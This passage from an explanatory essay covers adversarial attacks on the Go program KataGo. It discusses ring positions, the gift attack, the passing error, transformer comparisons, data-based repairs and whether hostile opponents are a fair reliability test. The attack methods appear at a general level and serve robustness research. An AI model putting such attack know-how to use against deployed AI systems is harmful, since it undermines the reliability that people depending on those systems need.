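KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had proposed that such a network might learn a local method of judging groups that fails on large ones. To test whether the convolutional design was the cause, Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With 32,768 visits, it played at about the level of top human professionals.

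The original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits without having trained against it. After further training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. The weakness can therefore occur without a convolutional design. A much deeper transformer might do better. *ResTNet* (2024), a hybrid of the two designs, was more resistant to ring positions but not immune.

This experiment doesn't rule out missing data as the explanation. Like KataGo, the transformer learned from its own games, which may have contained few rings for the same reason. A better test would be to train both designs on the same varied collection of rings and then compare them on rings of other shapes.

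### Repairs that did not become a general rule

Each time Wu or the researchers added examples of a known attack, KataGo became much better at resisting it, which supports the view that missing data causes failures. The new attacks that followed support the critics, who can point out that a person learns the general rule from a few examples, whereas KataGo had trained on many ring positions without learning it.

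Supporters of more data can reply that the nine rounds supplied many games but little variety, since each round trained KataGo against a single attacker with its own usual type of ring. A covering array could vary factors such as the ring's size, position and the shape of the group inside. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program.

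This reply fits the gift attack less well. The attack involves no ring, so even training that thoroughly covered a list of ring factors would have missed it. Someone had to discover this kind of position before anyone could add it to the list.

Methods that find weaknesses with less computation would help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for varied situations in which a program fails, without training an opponent. The researchers also suggest training against a population of different players instead of copies of one, which might expose errors that self-play does not. The 2024 tests did not include the larger KataGo networks that began to appear in May of that year, so they don't show how well those networks resist new attacks.

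### Whether a hostile opponent is a fair test

One objection is that the attacker played about a million training games to learn how to make KataGo fail, whereas patients and people in traffic, such as a child who runs into the road, aren't looking for a system's weaknesses. A car can also slow down when a situation is unclear, while a Go program has to choose a move.

The objection is right about average failure rates, which depend on how often each situation occurs. If one ordinary game in 100,000 contained a dangerous ring and KataGo lost every such game, rings would add only 0.001 percentage points to its loss rate. The attacker wins so often mainly because it sets up a ring in nearly every game. It also picks the rings that KataGo handles worst, so its 97% win rate isn't an estimate of how often KataGo fails against rings in general.

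The attacker, like simulated road users trained to cause critical moments, shows that a failure exists, but its win rate doesn't measure how often the failure would occur in normal use. Estimating that would require knowing how often rings form in ordinary games, which neither Go study measured.

Worst-case reliability depends on the situation a system handles worst, however rare. That matters when a single failure can kill someone, or when a system such as a large robotaxi fleet meets so many situations that rare ones keep occurring. A rare situation can also become common without a hostile opponent, for instance when the fleet moves to a new city.

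KataGo sometimes lost to programs that had no knowledge of its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tested one program that placed stones at random and another that placed them at random near the edge. A network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training lost every game to both when it played without search. A little search made it much harder to beat, and the passing rule stopped both attacks. The programs' moves were so strange that the network had not learned to handle them.

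Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the passing error or the rings before their attacks. KataGo had rarely failed against ordinary opponents in those years, and nobody had seen from its games that it made a mistake a beginner could avoid.
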